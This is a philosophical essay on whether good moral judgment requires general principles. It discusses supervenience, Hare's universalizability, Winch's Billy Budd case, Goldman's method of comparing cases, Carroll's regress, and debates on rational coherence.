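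Some generalists have tried to derive principles from supervenience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, which starts with a complete natural description of a possible world in which a certain act is right. By supervenience, the corresponding act is right in any world that fits the description. If we do the same for every other possible right act and join the descriptions with "or", we get a true general statement of the form "if an act has N₁ or N₂ or N₃ and so on, it is right".

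Nobody could use this statement to judge a new case, because each description covers a whole world and there may be infinitely many of them. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore add the premise that the descriptions must have something in common, because finite people could not otherwise have learned to use the word "right". Dancy denies this and replies that people may learn the word from typical examples, much as they learn "bird" although penguins cannot fly. Both sides agree that supervenience alone does not produce a usable principle.

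Supervenience also does not explain why any act is wrong. The complete description of the embezzlement includes the colour of the manager's tie, which did not help to make it wrong. Dancy argues that supervenience cannot capture the way non-moral features make an act right or wrong, though *Particularism and Supervenience* defends the thesis against him. Roberts, in *The Truth in the Truth in Particularism*, reports that Joseph Raz also considered supervenience irrelevant. Fogal and Risberg (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, argue that general moral principles help to explain particular moral facts, and that this is why supervenience holds. If they are right, there are principles that serve as standards, but a judge still cannot work out those principles from supervenience alone.

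### Universalizability

Hare's universalizability requirement, which extends a moral judgment to every relevantly similar case, is a much stronger link. He compared moral words to descriptive ones. Someone who calls a thing red must also call red anything like it in the relevant respect, or we would not understand what she meant. Similarly, someone who thinks he ought to do something must think so because of some features of his situation. Hare held that he must be able to describe these features without naming particular people, and that his judgment then applies to anyone in a situation with those features.

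In Hare's best-known example, from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law allows creditors to have their debtors imprisoned. B is inclined to say that he ought to have A imprisoned. If his own debt to C is relevantly similar, he must accept that C ought to have him imprisoned. If he cannot accept this, he must withdraw his judgment about A. Hare thought the argument would work even if B owed nobody anything, since B could imagine being in A's place.

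On this view, every moral judgment made for a reason commits the judge to something like a principle. Particularists object that this assumes too much about reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy considers critics who say that consistency in ethics just means treating a feature as the same reason wherever it occurs. He answers that they are begging the question, because holists deny that a feature is always the same reason.

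Whether this objection works against Hare depends on what "relevantly similar" means. Suppose B's reason for having A imprisoned is that A can pay and refuses to. If two cases are relevantly similar whenever they share the judge's reason, B must say the same about any debtor who can pay and refuses to. But C may have obtained B's promise to pay by fraud, and a holist would say that B's refusal to pay is then no reason to imprison him. On this reading, universalizability does assume, without saying so, that a reason in one case is also a reason in others.

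We could instead count two cases as relevantly similar only if they also share every enabler and have no new disablers. A holist can accept this, but B could apply it with confidence only if he knew every condition that might matter. It still requires more of him than supervenience does. B must find something about C's claim that makes it weaker than his own claim on A. "This time the debtor is me" is not enough, because A could say the same.

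### Winch and Billy Budd

Peter Winch (1965) argued that some moral judgments are not universalizable. When a person decides what he ought to do, he may not be committed to any view about what others ought to do in the same situation.

Winch's example comes from Herman Melville's novel *Billy Budd*. Claggart, a malicious superior, falsely accuses the sailor Billy of inciting mutiny. Billy, too outraged to speak, strikes Claggart and kills him. Captain Vere considers Billy innocent but concludes that he must apply military law and condemn him. Vaughan (2025) explains in *Moral Particulars in Literature* that Winch imagined himself in Vere's position and found that he could not have condemned Billy. Yet Winch believed that Vere had acted correctly, and did not claim to have noticed anything that Vere had missed.

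Winch judges that Vere ought to condemn Billy, but that he himself, in Vere's place, ought not to. A Kantian would reply that these judgments cannot both be correct, since one is that Billy ought to hang and the other is that he ought not to. But they are about different agents, so they contradict each other only if everyone ought to do whatever one person ought to do in the same situation, which Winch denies.

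Vaughan also describes a better objection, that Vere did not see his decision as personal but thought anyone in his position ought to uphold the law. If so, Winch can agree that Vere should have condemned Billy, but not with everything Vere believed. Alweiss (2003), in *On Moral Dilemmas*, argues that Winch's examples do not show that moral issues have a force independent of moral theory, because people face dilemmas only when theory fails to give them an answer. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, by contrast, maintains that nobody has successfully refuted Winch. Many moral realists would insist that either Vere or Winch must have misperceived the situation, but it is not clear what either failed to see.

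A defender of Hare could say that Vere and Winch differ in character in a relevant way. Perhaps Vere could condemn an innocent man with integrity, and Winch could not. Winch's judgment would then apply to everyone like him. This saves universalizability, but a coward might excuse himself in the same way, by saying that he was not the sort of person who could attempt a rescue. We would need a way to separate traits that change what a person ought to do from traits that only make him likely to do wrong.

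Even if Winch is right, his exception is narrow. It would allow Vere and Winch to decide the same case differently, but it would not allow Vere to condemn Billy and then spare the next sailor who did the same thing for the same reasons. It also does not cover someone judging other people's conduct, like the listener in the lunch cases. Zaibert (2021), in *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking*, concludes that the principle of treating like cases alike does in a sense survive challenges of this kind, though this is not "an unqualified victory".

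### How much a judge must be able to explain

Dancy thinks a case-by-case judge can reject Hare's requirement without being irrational, since he asks only that her beliefs can all be true together. Critics also ask how moral choice would then differ from choosing chocolates, where someone may take a rum truffle one day and a peppermint cream the next without having to justify the change. Dancy replies that moral choices, unlike normal choices between chocolates, rest on weighty reasons.

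The reply about belief is correct, but people expect beliefs to be justified as well as consistent. Suppose a man believes that one mushroom is poisonous and that another, which looks just like it and grows beside it, is safe. Both beliefs could be true. But if he has no reason to distinguish the mushrooms, at least one belief is unjustified, and he would be foolish to eat either. Similarly, a judge who condemns one broken promise and excuses another like it has not contradicted herself, but if she can find no reason for treating them differently, she has little reason to trust both verdicts.

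Dancy distinguishes three demands we might make of someone who judges similar cases differently. The least strict is that there must be a relevant difference between the cases, even if she has no idea what it is. A stricter demand is that she must be able to suggest what the difference is. The strictest is that she must be able to state it as a principle that covers all similar cases. Dancy leaves open which demand is right, but suggests that the answer might be what separates particularists from generalists in practice.

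The least strict demand is too easy to meet, because a listener who says the two lunch promises must differ somehow, though she cannot think how, will never have to change her mind. She may still be right to take her reaction seriously. A social worker who feels uneasy about one of two similar families may have noticed something she cannot yet put into words. Her unease is a reason to visit the family again, but it would not justify taking their children away.

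The strictest demand, for a principle with every exception stated, is excessive. The principle that one may break a trivial promise to help anyone who is injured is false if the injury is a grazed knee, or if an ambulance has already arrived. The listener can be right that the cyclist's injury excused the man without knowing every such exception.

That leaves the demand that she name a difference. Any two cases differ in countless ways, so she can always name one. The demand has force only if some differences don't count.

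### Goldman's method

Goldman (2001), in *Moral reasoning without rules*, proposes a test for which differences between cases count. He agrees with particularists that rules cannot capture our moral judgments, because a usable rule can mention only a few factors, whereas many factors matter and they interact unpredictably. But he objects that particularists leave no room for genuine reasoning or argument.

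Goldman's central requirement is that we must not judge two cases differently unless we can cite a morally relevant difference between them. This difference must also matter in some other cases, though not necessarily in all of them. He argues that relevant factors reflect values and that a person cannot maintain a value that never comes up again, so reasons must be general, even if they are not universal.

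Under this method, the judge first identifies the values or interests that compete in the difficult case. She then finds settled cases in which she knows which of these values takes priority, making sure that her verdicts on them are reflective, informed and sensitive. Finally, she looks for relevant differences between the settled cases and the difficult one, or for other settled cases that resemble it more closely. Goldman applies the method to doctor-assisted suicide, but the two lunch promises will serve as a simpler example.

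Suppose a third person misses a lunch she promised to have with a friend because, on her way there, she met a lost and confused old man and stayed with him until his daughter came. Keeping one's word competes here with helping a stranger, as it did in two cases the listener has already settled. The listener put helping first in the case of the injured cyclist and the promise first in the case of the flat tyre. She checks these verdicts and still accepts them, although she might not if the driver had been stuck on a dark motorway.

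The old man was not injured, so in this respect his case is more like the driver's. But unlike the driver, he could not have managed alone. The listener suggests that this is why the woman was right to stay. Whether someone can manage alone surely matters in other cases too, since it is much worse to leave a small child at a railway station than to leave an adult there. It does not matter in every case. A burglar stuck in a window may be unable to climb in without help, but that is no reason to help him. The excuse therefore passes Goldman's test.

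In a fourth case, a man misses lunch because he stops to help a driver change a flat tyre, and the driver turns out to be a famous actor. The listener is inclined to excuse him, and she can point to the driver's fame as a difference from the first flat tyre case. But in other cases, she does not think that fame affects whom people should help. If the actor and a stranger were both stranded, she would not say that the man should help the actor first. Nor would she think that the cyclist's injuries were more urgent if he were famous. Fame therefore does not justify different verdicts on the two flat tyre cases, and unless she finds a difference that does, she must condemn the man or excuse the woman who stopped for the first driver.

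There may be a better difference between the cases. If the actor was due on stage and 800 people were waiting, the listener could point out that delaying a crowd is generally worse than delaying one person. This difference is relevant, but it does not settle whether the man acted rightly. She still has to judge whether sparing the audience's evening justified breaking a promise, because she can use Goldman's test to tell that a consideration is relevant, but not how much weight it has.

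The example also shows why the method may not lead everyone to the same answer. The old man's case is closer to the driver's if we compare injuries, but closer to the cyclist's if we compare how much help each person needed. In a review of Goldman's 2002 book *Practical Rules*, Richardson objects that Goldman has no measure of which settled case is "closest". He also thinks the idea of a maximally coherent set of judgments is too vague for us to know when the reasoning is finished.

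It is also unclear what it takes for a difference to matter elsewhere. Fame does matter in some cases, and may be a reason to take more care over someone's privacy, for example. If that were enough, the excuse about the actor would pass. The listener has to ask whether fame matters elsewhere to the same kind of question, namely whom to help, and deciding which questions are of the same kind takes judgment.

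Still, comparing cases can give someone reason to doubt a verdict. Peter Singer asked why people think they must save a child who is drowning in a nearby pond, even if doing so ruins a new suit, but need not give up luxuries to feed a starving child abroad. Someone might answer that the starving child is far away. If she finds, on reflection, that distance does not matter in itself, she needs another answer, perhaps that many other people could help the starving child. Singer then adds bystanders who do nothing to the pond case, and argues that she must still save the drowning child. As Paulo describes it, each time she proposes a difference, she has to compare a new pair of cases.

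This would not move someone who sincerely believes that distance matters and judges other cases accordingly. Similarly, a man who thinks that foreigners' suffering counts for less can cite nationality in case after case, and this difference will pass Goldman's test because it keeps recurring. Goldman can reply that the man's settled verdicts are biased and insensitive, and that he needs experiences that would widen his sympathy. This reply is good, but it relies on the quality of the verdicts that go into the method rather than on how well they fit together.

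In his book, Goldman also accepts that judges sometimes need rules. He imagines a bankruptcy judge who must decide whether to evict an elderly widow. Letting the widow stay may be the best decision in her case, but the cumulative effect could be harmful if many judges reasoned this way. Richardson asks which effects Goldman has in mind. If Goldman means the actual effects of this judge's decision, the judge can simply take them into account. If he means the effects that would follow if every judge did the same, he needs to explain why they should matter to this judge.

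### Is "treat like cases alike" a principle?

Goldman's judge always treats like cases alike. This requirement is general, so someone might object that she relies on a general principle after all. But it is not an absolute principle, because it does not imply that any kind of act is wrong, and it is not a contributory principle, because it does not identify any feature that counts for or against an act. A listener could satisfy it by condemning everyone who missed lunch or by excusing them all.

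Goldman distinguishes genuine rules, which state in purely non-moral terms what is required or permitted, from "pseudorules", which need moral or normative terms. By this standard, "treat like cases alike" is a pseudorule, because "alike" means alike in the ways that matter morally. Richardson doubts that the distinction is important in general. He points out that even "stop at red lights" refers to official traffic lights, and that a driver in Las Vegas who stopped for every red neon sign would have misunderstood it. But the distinction helps show why someone who had only the requirement to treat like cases alike could not work out what to do.

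Goldman's demand for a relevant difference between cases judged differently is better thought of as a requirement on how to judge, like the requirement not to believe contradictions. Particularists can accept such requirements, since they deny only that moral thought depends on moral principles. But Goldman's version would change how a case-by-case judge works. Dancy says that experience of other cases can inform her judgment without constraining it. On Goldman's view, her settled verdicts do constrain it. If she judges a new case differently from an old one and cannot find a relevant difference between them, she must change one of the verdicts.

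Goldman's claim that a relevant difference must matter elsewhere is harder for a particularist to accept. The claim is trivial if "elsewhere" includes exact duplicates, because a feature that matters in one case would also matter in a duplicate of it. To rule anything out, it must mean that the feature matters in noticeably different cases. It is then a general claim about reasons, though a modest one that does not say which features are reasons. A particularist could ask why a feature should not matter just once. But a judge who relied on such a feature would have no other case to check it against, and anyone who disagreed with her could do little more than look at the case again.

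### Reflective equilibrium and coherent theories

John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium also aims to make moral judgments fit together, but it gives principles a larger role. A person begins with the judgments she is most confident of and looks for principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises one or the other, and continues until they agree. The listener might first try the principle that one may break a trivial promise to help a stranger only if the stranger is injured. This fits her verdicts on the cyclist and the first flat tyre, but not her verdict on the lost old man. She could extend the principle to people who cannot manage alone, or keep it and decide that the woman should have gone to lunch.

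Goldman rejects this method because he thinks rules have no independent force. If the listener's principle only summarised her earlier verdicts, it would be odd for her to save it by changing her mind about the old man. Richardson replies that Rawls counts considered judgments at every level of generality, and that Goldman has no good reason to count only particular ones. Someone may be more certain that race does not affect what people owe one another than of most of her verdicts on cases.

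Richardson seems to be right that such convictions can be useful. Someone who grew up with racially prejudiced verdicts on many kinds of case might never discover the problem by comparing them, whereas a general conviction about race would give her a reason to doubt them all at once. Goldman could answer that she is confident of the general claim only because she has seen particular cases in which race plainly did not matter. If so, she could appeal to those cases directly. Paulo, who is sympathetic to reasoning from cases, also thinks that comparing similar cases is not enough, and argues that the reasons for being consistent also support formulating more abstract norms.

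Both methods concern how well a person's moral judgments fit together, whereas Sayre-McCord (1985), in *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, asks what makes a moral theory coherent. He gives three conditions. The theory's principles must be consistent, so that they could never give conflicting directives. They must be connected, so that a path of justification links each principle to all the others. The theory must also be complete, answering every moral question it recognises as legitimate. These conditions concern only how the principles relate to one another, so a theory could satisfy all three without implying a single verdict that anyone finds plausible.

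Utilitarianism meets the conditions easily, because one principle settles every conflict, justifies every lesser rule and answers every question. A theory with several basic principles, like Ross's, does not meet them easily, because its principles can conflict and it needs some way to rank them. If nothing justifies the ranking, the theory is not fully connected. If something does, Sayre-McCord argues, that justification becomes the theory's real first principle. But having only one principle is not enough. A theory whose only principle was to keep promises would give conflicting directives to anyone who had made two promises and could not keep both.

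Sayre-McCord then argues that people should not require the theories they use to guide action to be coherent in this sense. Our moral convictions will most probably support principles that conflict, so a theorist who insists on coherence will have to abandon some of those convictions. He even regards a theory's coherence as overwhelming evidence that it is wrong. A utilitarian would answer that we should often give up the convictions instead. But a case-by-case judge does not have to settle that dispute to make her verdicts consistent. She has no set of principles to connect or complete, and when two of her verdicts seem to clash, she can look for a relevant difference between the cases or change one of the verdicts.

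## What logic, facts and intentions require in every case

When a judge gives up a verdict because it contradicts another, she relies on logic. She also relies on what she knows about how the world works, and if she is reasonable, she does what she has concluded she ought to do. Each of these seems to place a requirement on her in every case, so a generalist might say that she has general principles after all.

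Particularists can accept what logic, facts and intentions require in every case, because these requirements are not moral principles. But if good reasoning depends on general rules, it would be a little surprising if good moral judgment did not.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

The best-known argument that reasoning cannot consist entirely of general rules is a comic dialogue from 1895. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise pick out a short piece of reasoning from Euclid:

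- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles points out that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has not yet accepted this claim, which they call C, but agrees to do so as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook.

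Achilles now thinks he has won, because Z follows from A, B and C. But the Tortoise notices a further claim, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Someone who didn't see that D was true might accept A, B and C but not Z. The Tortoise grants D too, then asks Achilles to write down E, the claim that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. Months later, the narrator finds that they have written down 1,001 steps and that the Tortoise expects several million more.

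In Carroll's dialogue, the Tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles offers but never draws the conclusion. Each time Achilles adds the step from premises to conclusion as another premise, the Tortoise needs a further step to reach the conclusion. At some point, a reasoner must move from premises to conclusion without first consulting a rule that tells her to. Peter Winch, as quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something". According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, nobody published a reply while Carroll was alive, but philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic.

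Saul Kripke later made a related point about adopting a rule of logic. A woman who never applies general statements to particular things might believe that all ravens are black and that the bird in the next room is a raven, yet not conclude that it is black. Telling her that whatever is true of all ravens is true of each raven would not help, because she would have to apply that general statement too. *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024) defends something close to Kripke's view for a significant class of basic logical principles. Williamson disagrees in *Accepting a Logic, Accepting a Theory*, arguing that people can come to accept a new logic much as they do a new scientific theory.

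A judge with moral principles is in the same position as Achilles. Suppose she holds that lying is wrong and knows that a remark was a lie. She still has to conclude that the remark was wrong, and a further principle that she should apply her principles would only add another premise. So she too relies on a competence that she did not get from any principle. Generalists therefore cannot object to the case-by-case judge merely for relying on such a competence.

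Her competence may still have a principle behind it, however. People who infer Q from "P" and "if P, then Q" seldom think about the rule, which logicians call modus ponens, but their inferences still fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a particularist who models moral skill on logical skill may prove too little. Particularism would then be true wherever people reason, and if Kant's supreme principle were like modus ponens, "Kantians could sleep easily". Carroll's regress is a good defence of judging without principles as guides, but leaves open whether good judgments conform to principles that serve as standards.

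### Logical particularism

The philosophers Gillman Payette and Nicole Wyatt deny that good reasoning depends on universal rules, even in logic. On the usual view, the argument "if it is day, it is light; it is day; so it is light" is valid because every argument of that form is valid. Payette and Wyatt hold instead that validity belongs to particular inferences. On their view, which they call logical particularism, a logical law can have exceptions, and formal systems are useful models of good reasoning rather than the source of its validity.

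Part of the case against exceptionless laws of logic is that philosophers have found apparent counterexamples to even the most secure ones. Vann McGee's counterexample to modus ponens is about the 1980 US presidential election. Polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. But this was not reasonable to believe, since Carter was in second place.

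Logical nihilists conclude from such examples that there are no logical laws. If they are right, and inferences need laws to be valid, then no inference is valid, including the one about daylight. Payette and Wyatt avoid this result by denying that inferences need laws. Martin (2022), in *Anti-Exceptionalism about Logic and the Burden of Explanation*, attributes to Descartes and Mill the related view that logic only generalises from arguments people already recognise as valid. On this view, a logical law doesn't explain why an argument is valid, just as "all swans are white" doesn't explain why a particular swan is white.

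Other philosophers doubt that the laws have exceptions. One reply to McGee is that his example concerns what it is reasonable to believe before an election, and does not show that modus ponens can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Dicher (2020), in *Requiem for logical nihilism*, argues that the nihilists' arguments fail and rest on a mistaken idea of what it means for logic to be general. Williamson (2022), in *Is Logic about Validity?*, challenges the assumption that logic is mainly about which arguments are valid. For Williamson, logical laws are unrestricted generalisations, such as that everything is identical to itself, and any such generalisation would be false if it had an exception.

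Logical particularism is also hard to argue for. Payette and Wyatt object to explaining an argument's validity by deducing it from logical laws, because the deduction would already rely on such laws. Martin replies that anyone who supports a theory of logic with evidence faces the same difficulty, because they have to make inferences from the evidence. Someone who rejects modus ponens because of McGee's example must reason that a valid form has no bad instances, that this is a bad instance, and that the form is therefore not valid. A logical particularist can say that this particular inference is good, but she could not appeal to a rule if an opponent denied it.

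Particularism is more plausible for everyday arguments like "I promised to lend my friend the car, so I ought to lend it", which no longer works if the friend used a threat to get the promise. *Particularism About Arguments* (Alhambra, 2024) separates three claims a generalist might make about such arguments: that most people rely on general rules when they argue, that it is better to argue that way, and that nobody could tell good arguments from bad ones without rules. Alhambra thinks particularists can accept all but the last. *An Unconscious Universal in the Mind is Like an Immaterial Dinner* (Marraud, 2022) traces an earlier debate, in the journal *Mind* from 1914 to 1919, about whether inferences rest on universal claims.

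A case-by-case judge need not take a side on logical particularism. Even if Payette and Wyatt are right, she could not dismiss a contradiction between her verdicts just by calling it an exception to logic. She would have to show what was unusual about the inference, as McGee did. His example depends on a conditional inside another conditional, and verdicts about broken promises rarely involve anything so complicated.

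### Facts that connect cases

Logic alone seldom reveals a contradiction between verdicts on different cases, but the factual beliefs behind the verdicts may contradict each other. Suppose a nurse mistakenly gives a healthy volunteer 10 milligrams of a drug, realises it that evening and says nothing. The judge believes that this dose cannot harm a healthy adult, so she excuses the nurse. She later hears that a student put the same dose of the drug in a healthy flatmate's tea as a joke, but the flatmate disliked the taste and poured it away. She condemns the student for risking the flatmate's life, because she believes that the dose can easily kill a healthy adult.

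Her verdicts do not contradict each other, since the nurse could have been right to say nothing and the student could have acted very badly. She has not treated like cases differently either, because a mistake at work is not much like a practical joke. But she cannot be right about the drug both times, and we do not need any moral principle to see this.

Once she notices the contradiction, she can look up the drug. If it is harmless, she can still condemn the student for secretly drugging someone, but not for nearly killing him. If it is lethal, she must stop excusing the nurse, who should have called a doctor at once. If it makes people ill without killing them, both her beliefs are false and she has to reconsider both verdicts.

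The contradiction depends on a generalisation. If she had believed only that one dose could not harm this volunteer and that another could have killed that flatmate, both beliefs might have been true, because the flatmate could have had a rare allergy. To connect the cases, she has to assume that the drug affects healthy adults in much the same way. So someone who judges moral questions case by case cannot judge pharmacology that way. Particularists can accept this, because they can say that context changes a poison's moral importance but not its effect on the liver. Doctors can also test the generalisation about the drug without agreeing about morals.

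Factual beliefs can connect verdicts in this way since a wrong act must be wrong because of its other features, such as putting someone's life at risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "because constraint" and treats it as common ground between particularists and generalists. If the judge could condemn the student without any reason, she would not need a belief about the drug, and there would be nothing to compare with her belief in the nurse's case.

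Philosophers disagree about whether moral principles are part of what makes a particular act wrong. Gideon Rosen and David Enoch think they are. They compare this to law, where an act is illegal partly because of what someone did and partly because the law forbids acts of that kind. Selim Berker thinks the act's non-moral features are enough to make it wrong, and that principles only identify those features. If Rosen and Enoch are right, the truth of the judge's verdicts depends on principles, even if she never thinks about one.

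Checking facts across cases is a good way to catch convenient assumptions. Someone who likes the nurse and dislikes the student may assume the drug is less dangerous when she judges the nurse than when she judges the student. She may never notice the inconsistency if she compares the nurse only with other nurses and the student's prank only with other pranks.

But many faults have nothing to do with the facts. Suppose two students play the same joke with a drug, and the judge condemns one and forgives the other because he is charming. She may believe exactly the same things about the drug both times, and nothing she could discover about it would show her that charm is no excuse. Nor would such discoveries correct someone who knows that the drug is lethal and sees nothing wrong with the joke. Dancy holds that people know without observation what is a reason for what, although he thinks that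 what counts as a reason varies from case to case. Critics find it odd that anyone could know this without observation when it could have been otherwise, but Dancy accepts this consequence.

### Fitting beliefs and intentions together

A judge can have consistent verdicts and accurate facts and still fail to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) discusses several requirements on how a person's attitudes fit together, of which three matter most here:

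- Consistency: do not believe something and also believe that it is false.
- Means and ends: do not intend to do something and believe that it requires a certain step, without intending to take that step.
- Acting on one's judgment: do not believe that you ought, all things considered, to do something without intending to do it.

*Reasons and Rationality* suggests that we are also required not to intend two things we believe we cannot both do. Many philosophers also think it incoherent to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such preferences matter most when someone makes a series of choices.

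We can often tell that a person violates one of these requirements without knowing which attitude is at fault. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would disagree about which belief he should give up, but they could agree that he should not hold both.

The requirements apply to wicked plans as well as good ones. In an example adapted from Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this means using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. Jo's attitudes do not fit together, but surely Jo has no reason to pick up the cleaver. Similarly, Ava, an environmental activist, has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life, but has no intention of doing it. There are two ways to state the requirement she violates:

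- Narrow scope: if Ava believes that she ought to do something, rationality requires her to intend to do it.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if Ava believes that she ought to do something, she intends to do it.

The narrow version and Ava's belief together imply, by modus ponens, that rationality requires her to intend to extinguish human life. The wide version does not imply this, because she can also satisfy it by giving up her belief. John Broome, a leading theorist of such requirements, defends the wide version for this reason.

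Kolodny and others object that the wide version treats both ways of becoming coherent as equally good. Suppose the judge concludes that she ought to report a friend for fraud, but cannot bring herself to intend to do it. She could reasonably form the intention because of her conclusion, but it would be much less reasonable to decide that the fraud was not so bad merely because she did not intend to report it. Defenders of the wide version reply that separate rules govern which attitudes a person may base on which. That seems fair, but it means that someone can satisfy the wide version's requirement by making excuses for herself.

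Jo could satisfy all these requirements by planning the murder more carefully, so they don't seem to be moral principles. Christine Korsgaard would disagree, because she thinks Kant's supreme principle is part of what it is to be a rational agent. But that claim needs its own argument, and a particularist can accept the requirement about means and ends without accepting her view.

The judge also doesn't have to consult the requirements. The chapter *Constructivism and particularism* maintains that Carroll's fable has implications for practical rationality too. Suppose a man intends to buy groceries today and believes that he must get on his bike now to do so, but doesn't form the intention to get on it. If we persuade him that he ought to intend the necessary means to his ends, he gains a belief but may still not form the intention. He needs a disposition to do what his plans require.

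### Does coherence come free?

Kolodny and Raz think even this may be mistaken, because if a person responds correctly to her reasons every time, her attitudes will fit together without any separate requirement that they should. Evidence never sufficiently supports both a claim and its denial, so someone who believes only what her evidence sufficiently supports will not believe both. Likewise, if she has good reason to pursue an end and knows what it requires, she normally has good reason to take the necessary steps. Raz called instrumental rationality a myth because he thought that taking the means to one's ends involved no special kind of rationality beyond responding to reasons.

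In *Why be rational?*, Kolodny (2005) argues that there are no reasons to satisfy such requirements as such. It is unclear what those reasons would be, and people do not usually treat the requirements as reasons. The woman who thinks she ought to report her friend does feel some pressure to intend to do it. Kolodny explains that this pressure comes from her beliefs about her reasons, for instance that the victims will lose their savings, and not from a further wish to have coherent attitudes.

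This would suit particularists well. Someone like McDowell's kind person, who sees what each situation calls for, would be coherent without trying to be. She would not need to be told to make her attitudes cohere, just as an accurate witness does not need to be told to make her statements agree.

Broome disagrees, although Daoust (2020) notes that Broome has found no argument that satisfies him for the claim that people ought to be coherent. According to a review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's book *The Normativity of Rationality*, anyone who concedes this point has difficulty explaining what a rational requirement is if people need have no reason to comply with it. But there are good objections to the claim that coherence comes automatically, and Broome has raised one.

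When reasons leave a choice open, they can allow attitudes that are incoherent together. Suppose a man may go to the supermarket today but need not. His reasons allow him to intend to go, and his evidence supports the belief that he must get on his bike to get there. Since he need not go, his reasons also allow him not to intend to get on the bike. Holding all three attitudes would be incoherent, even though each is allowed on its own. The same can happen with degrees of confidence. If his evidence allows him to be either 60 or 61 per cent confident that it will rain, it also allows him to be either 40 or 39 per cent confident that it will not. He could then be 61 per cent confident of rain and 40 per cent confident of no rain, which adds up to 101 per cent instead of 100.

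Kolodny has replied that forming an intention can change a person's reasons, so once the man intends to go, he has a new reason to get on the bike. Kiesewetter says that someone who keeps intentions he will not carry out is likely to waste time and effort. These replies may work for the supermarket example, but both allow an earlier decision to affect what a person should do now. A judge who looked only at the features of the present case, and not at her earlier decisions, would miss this effect.

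### When evidence and coherence conflict

Worsnip's *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited* describes cases in which following the evidence seems to make a person incoherent. One kind comes from the preface paradox, in which an author believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake.

Suppose a careful judge has given 300 verdicts, each 99 per cent likely to be right, and that her mistakes are independent of one another. The chance that all 300 are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Her evidence therefore supports each verdict and also strongly supports the claim that at least one of them is wrong, although these 301 beliefs cannot all be true.

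Worsnip considers a person who is 95 per cent likely to have made a mistake. If her evidence requires or merely allows her to believe that she has, she can respond correctly to it and still have inconsistent beliefs. If her evidence forbids this belief, we need to know why, and the only good answer Worsnip sees is that the belief would make her inconsistent. In that case, consistency helps determine what the evidence requires, so it is not merely a by-product of following the evidence.

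Kolodny's side can reply that her beliefs are inconsistent but not irrational. Worsnip thinks this begs the question, because it assumes that rational belief is only a matter of following the evidence. Perhaps it does, but she would hardly seem more reasonable if she refused to admit that she had probably made a mistake somewhere. It may be too much to ask that all of a fallible person's beliefs be consistent, but contradictions can still matter. When two beliefs about one drug contradict each other, she can investigate that drug, whereas a general suspicion about 300 verdicts gives her no particular one to check.

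Worsnip's other kind of case involves evidence about what the evidence supports. The detective Miss Marple and her great-niMabel search a mansion after a murder and find nothing that points to anyone. Miss Marple, who is very good at assessing evidence, makes a rare mistake and tells Mabel that the clues support believing that the vicar did it. Mabel now has strong evidence that her evidence points to the vicar. She has weaker evidence that he is guilty, because Miss Marple's remark was about the clues, and clues can mislead. In some versions, Mabel's evidence may support believing that she ought to think the vicar guilty, without supporting the belief that he is guilty.

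If Mabel follows her evidence on both questions, she will hold back from a belief that she thinks her evidence demands. Worsnip had already argued in *The Conflict of Evidence and Coherence* (2018) that evidence and coherence can conflict in this way. Silva questioned this solution to the puzzle in *Can Worsnip’s Strategy Solve the Puzzle of Misleading Higher-Order Apparent Evidence?* (2018). Worsnip now adds that Mabel should put coherence first. She cannot know that Miss Marple's testimony about the evidence is misleading, which excuses her for not following her evidence on both questions but not for being incoherent. Worsnip has found no similar answer for the preface paradox.

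A second argument for the same conclusion is more relevant to moral judgment. Worsnip imagines someone who keeps a promise to come to lunch only because he believes a tornado will strike anyone who breaks a promise. He does the right thing, and the promise is his reason, but he does not understand why it is a reason. Worsnip concludes that responding properly to a reason requires some understanding of why it counts, and that a person cannot have this understanding while believing her reasons forbid what she is doing.

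If this is right, sensitivity to reasons already involves some coherence. A judge who spares a defendant while sincerely believing she has no good reason to is not responding well to the case, even if her verdict happens to be right. But Nomy Arpaly argues that people sometimes act more rationally when they go against their best judgment, because they are responding to good reasons they overlooked in forming it. The judge might be reluctant to punish because of a good reason she hasn't recognized. She should then treat the conflict between her reluctance and her opinion as a reason to reexamine the case, rather than automatically siding with her opinion.

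### A good but imperfect judge

Kolodny's argument is about someone who always responds correctly. If a judge sometimes makes mistakes, a contradiction may be the first sign that they have made one.

Suppose she is right 95 per cent of the time about whether a dose of a drug is dangerous, and that her mistakes are independent. Before she compares her beliefs in the nurse's and student's cases, she can be 95 per cent confident of each. Once she sees that they conflict, she knows that at least one is wrong. Beforehand, there was a 4.75 per cent chance that only the first was right, the same chance that only the second was, and a 0.25 per cent chance that both were wrong. These add up to 9.75 per cent, so her confidence in each belief should fall to 4.75 divided by 9.75, or about 49 per cent. She should therefore stop relying on either belief until she has checked, even though she has learned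 nothing new about the drug.

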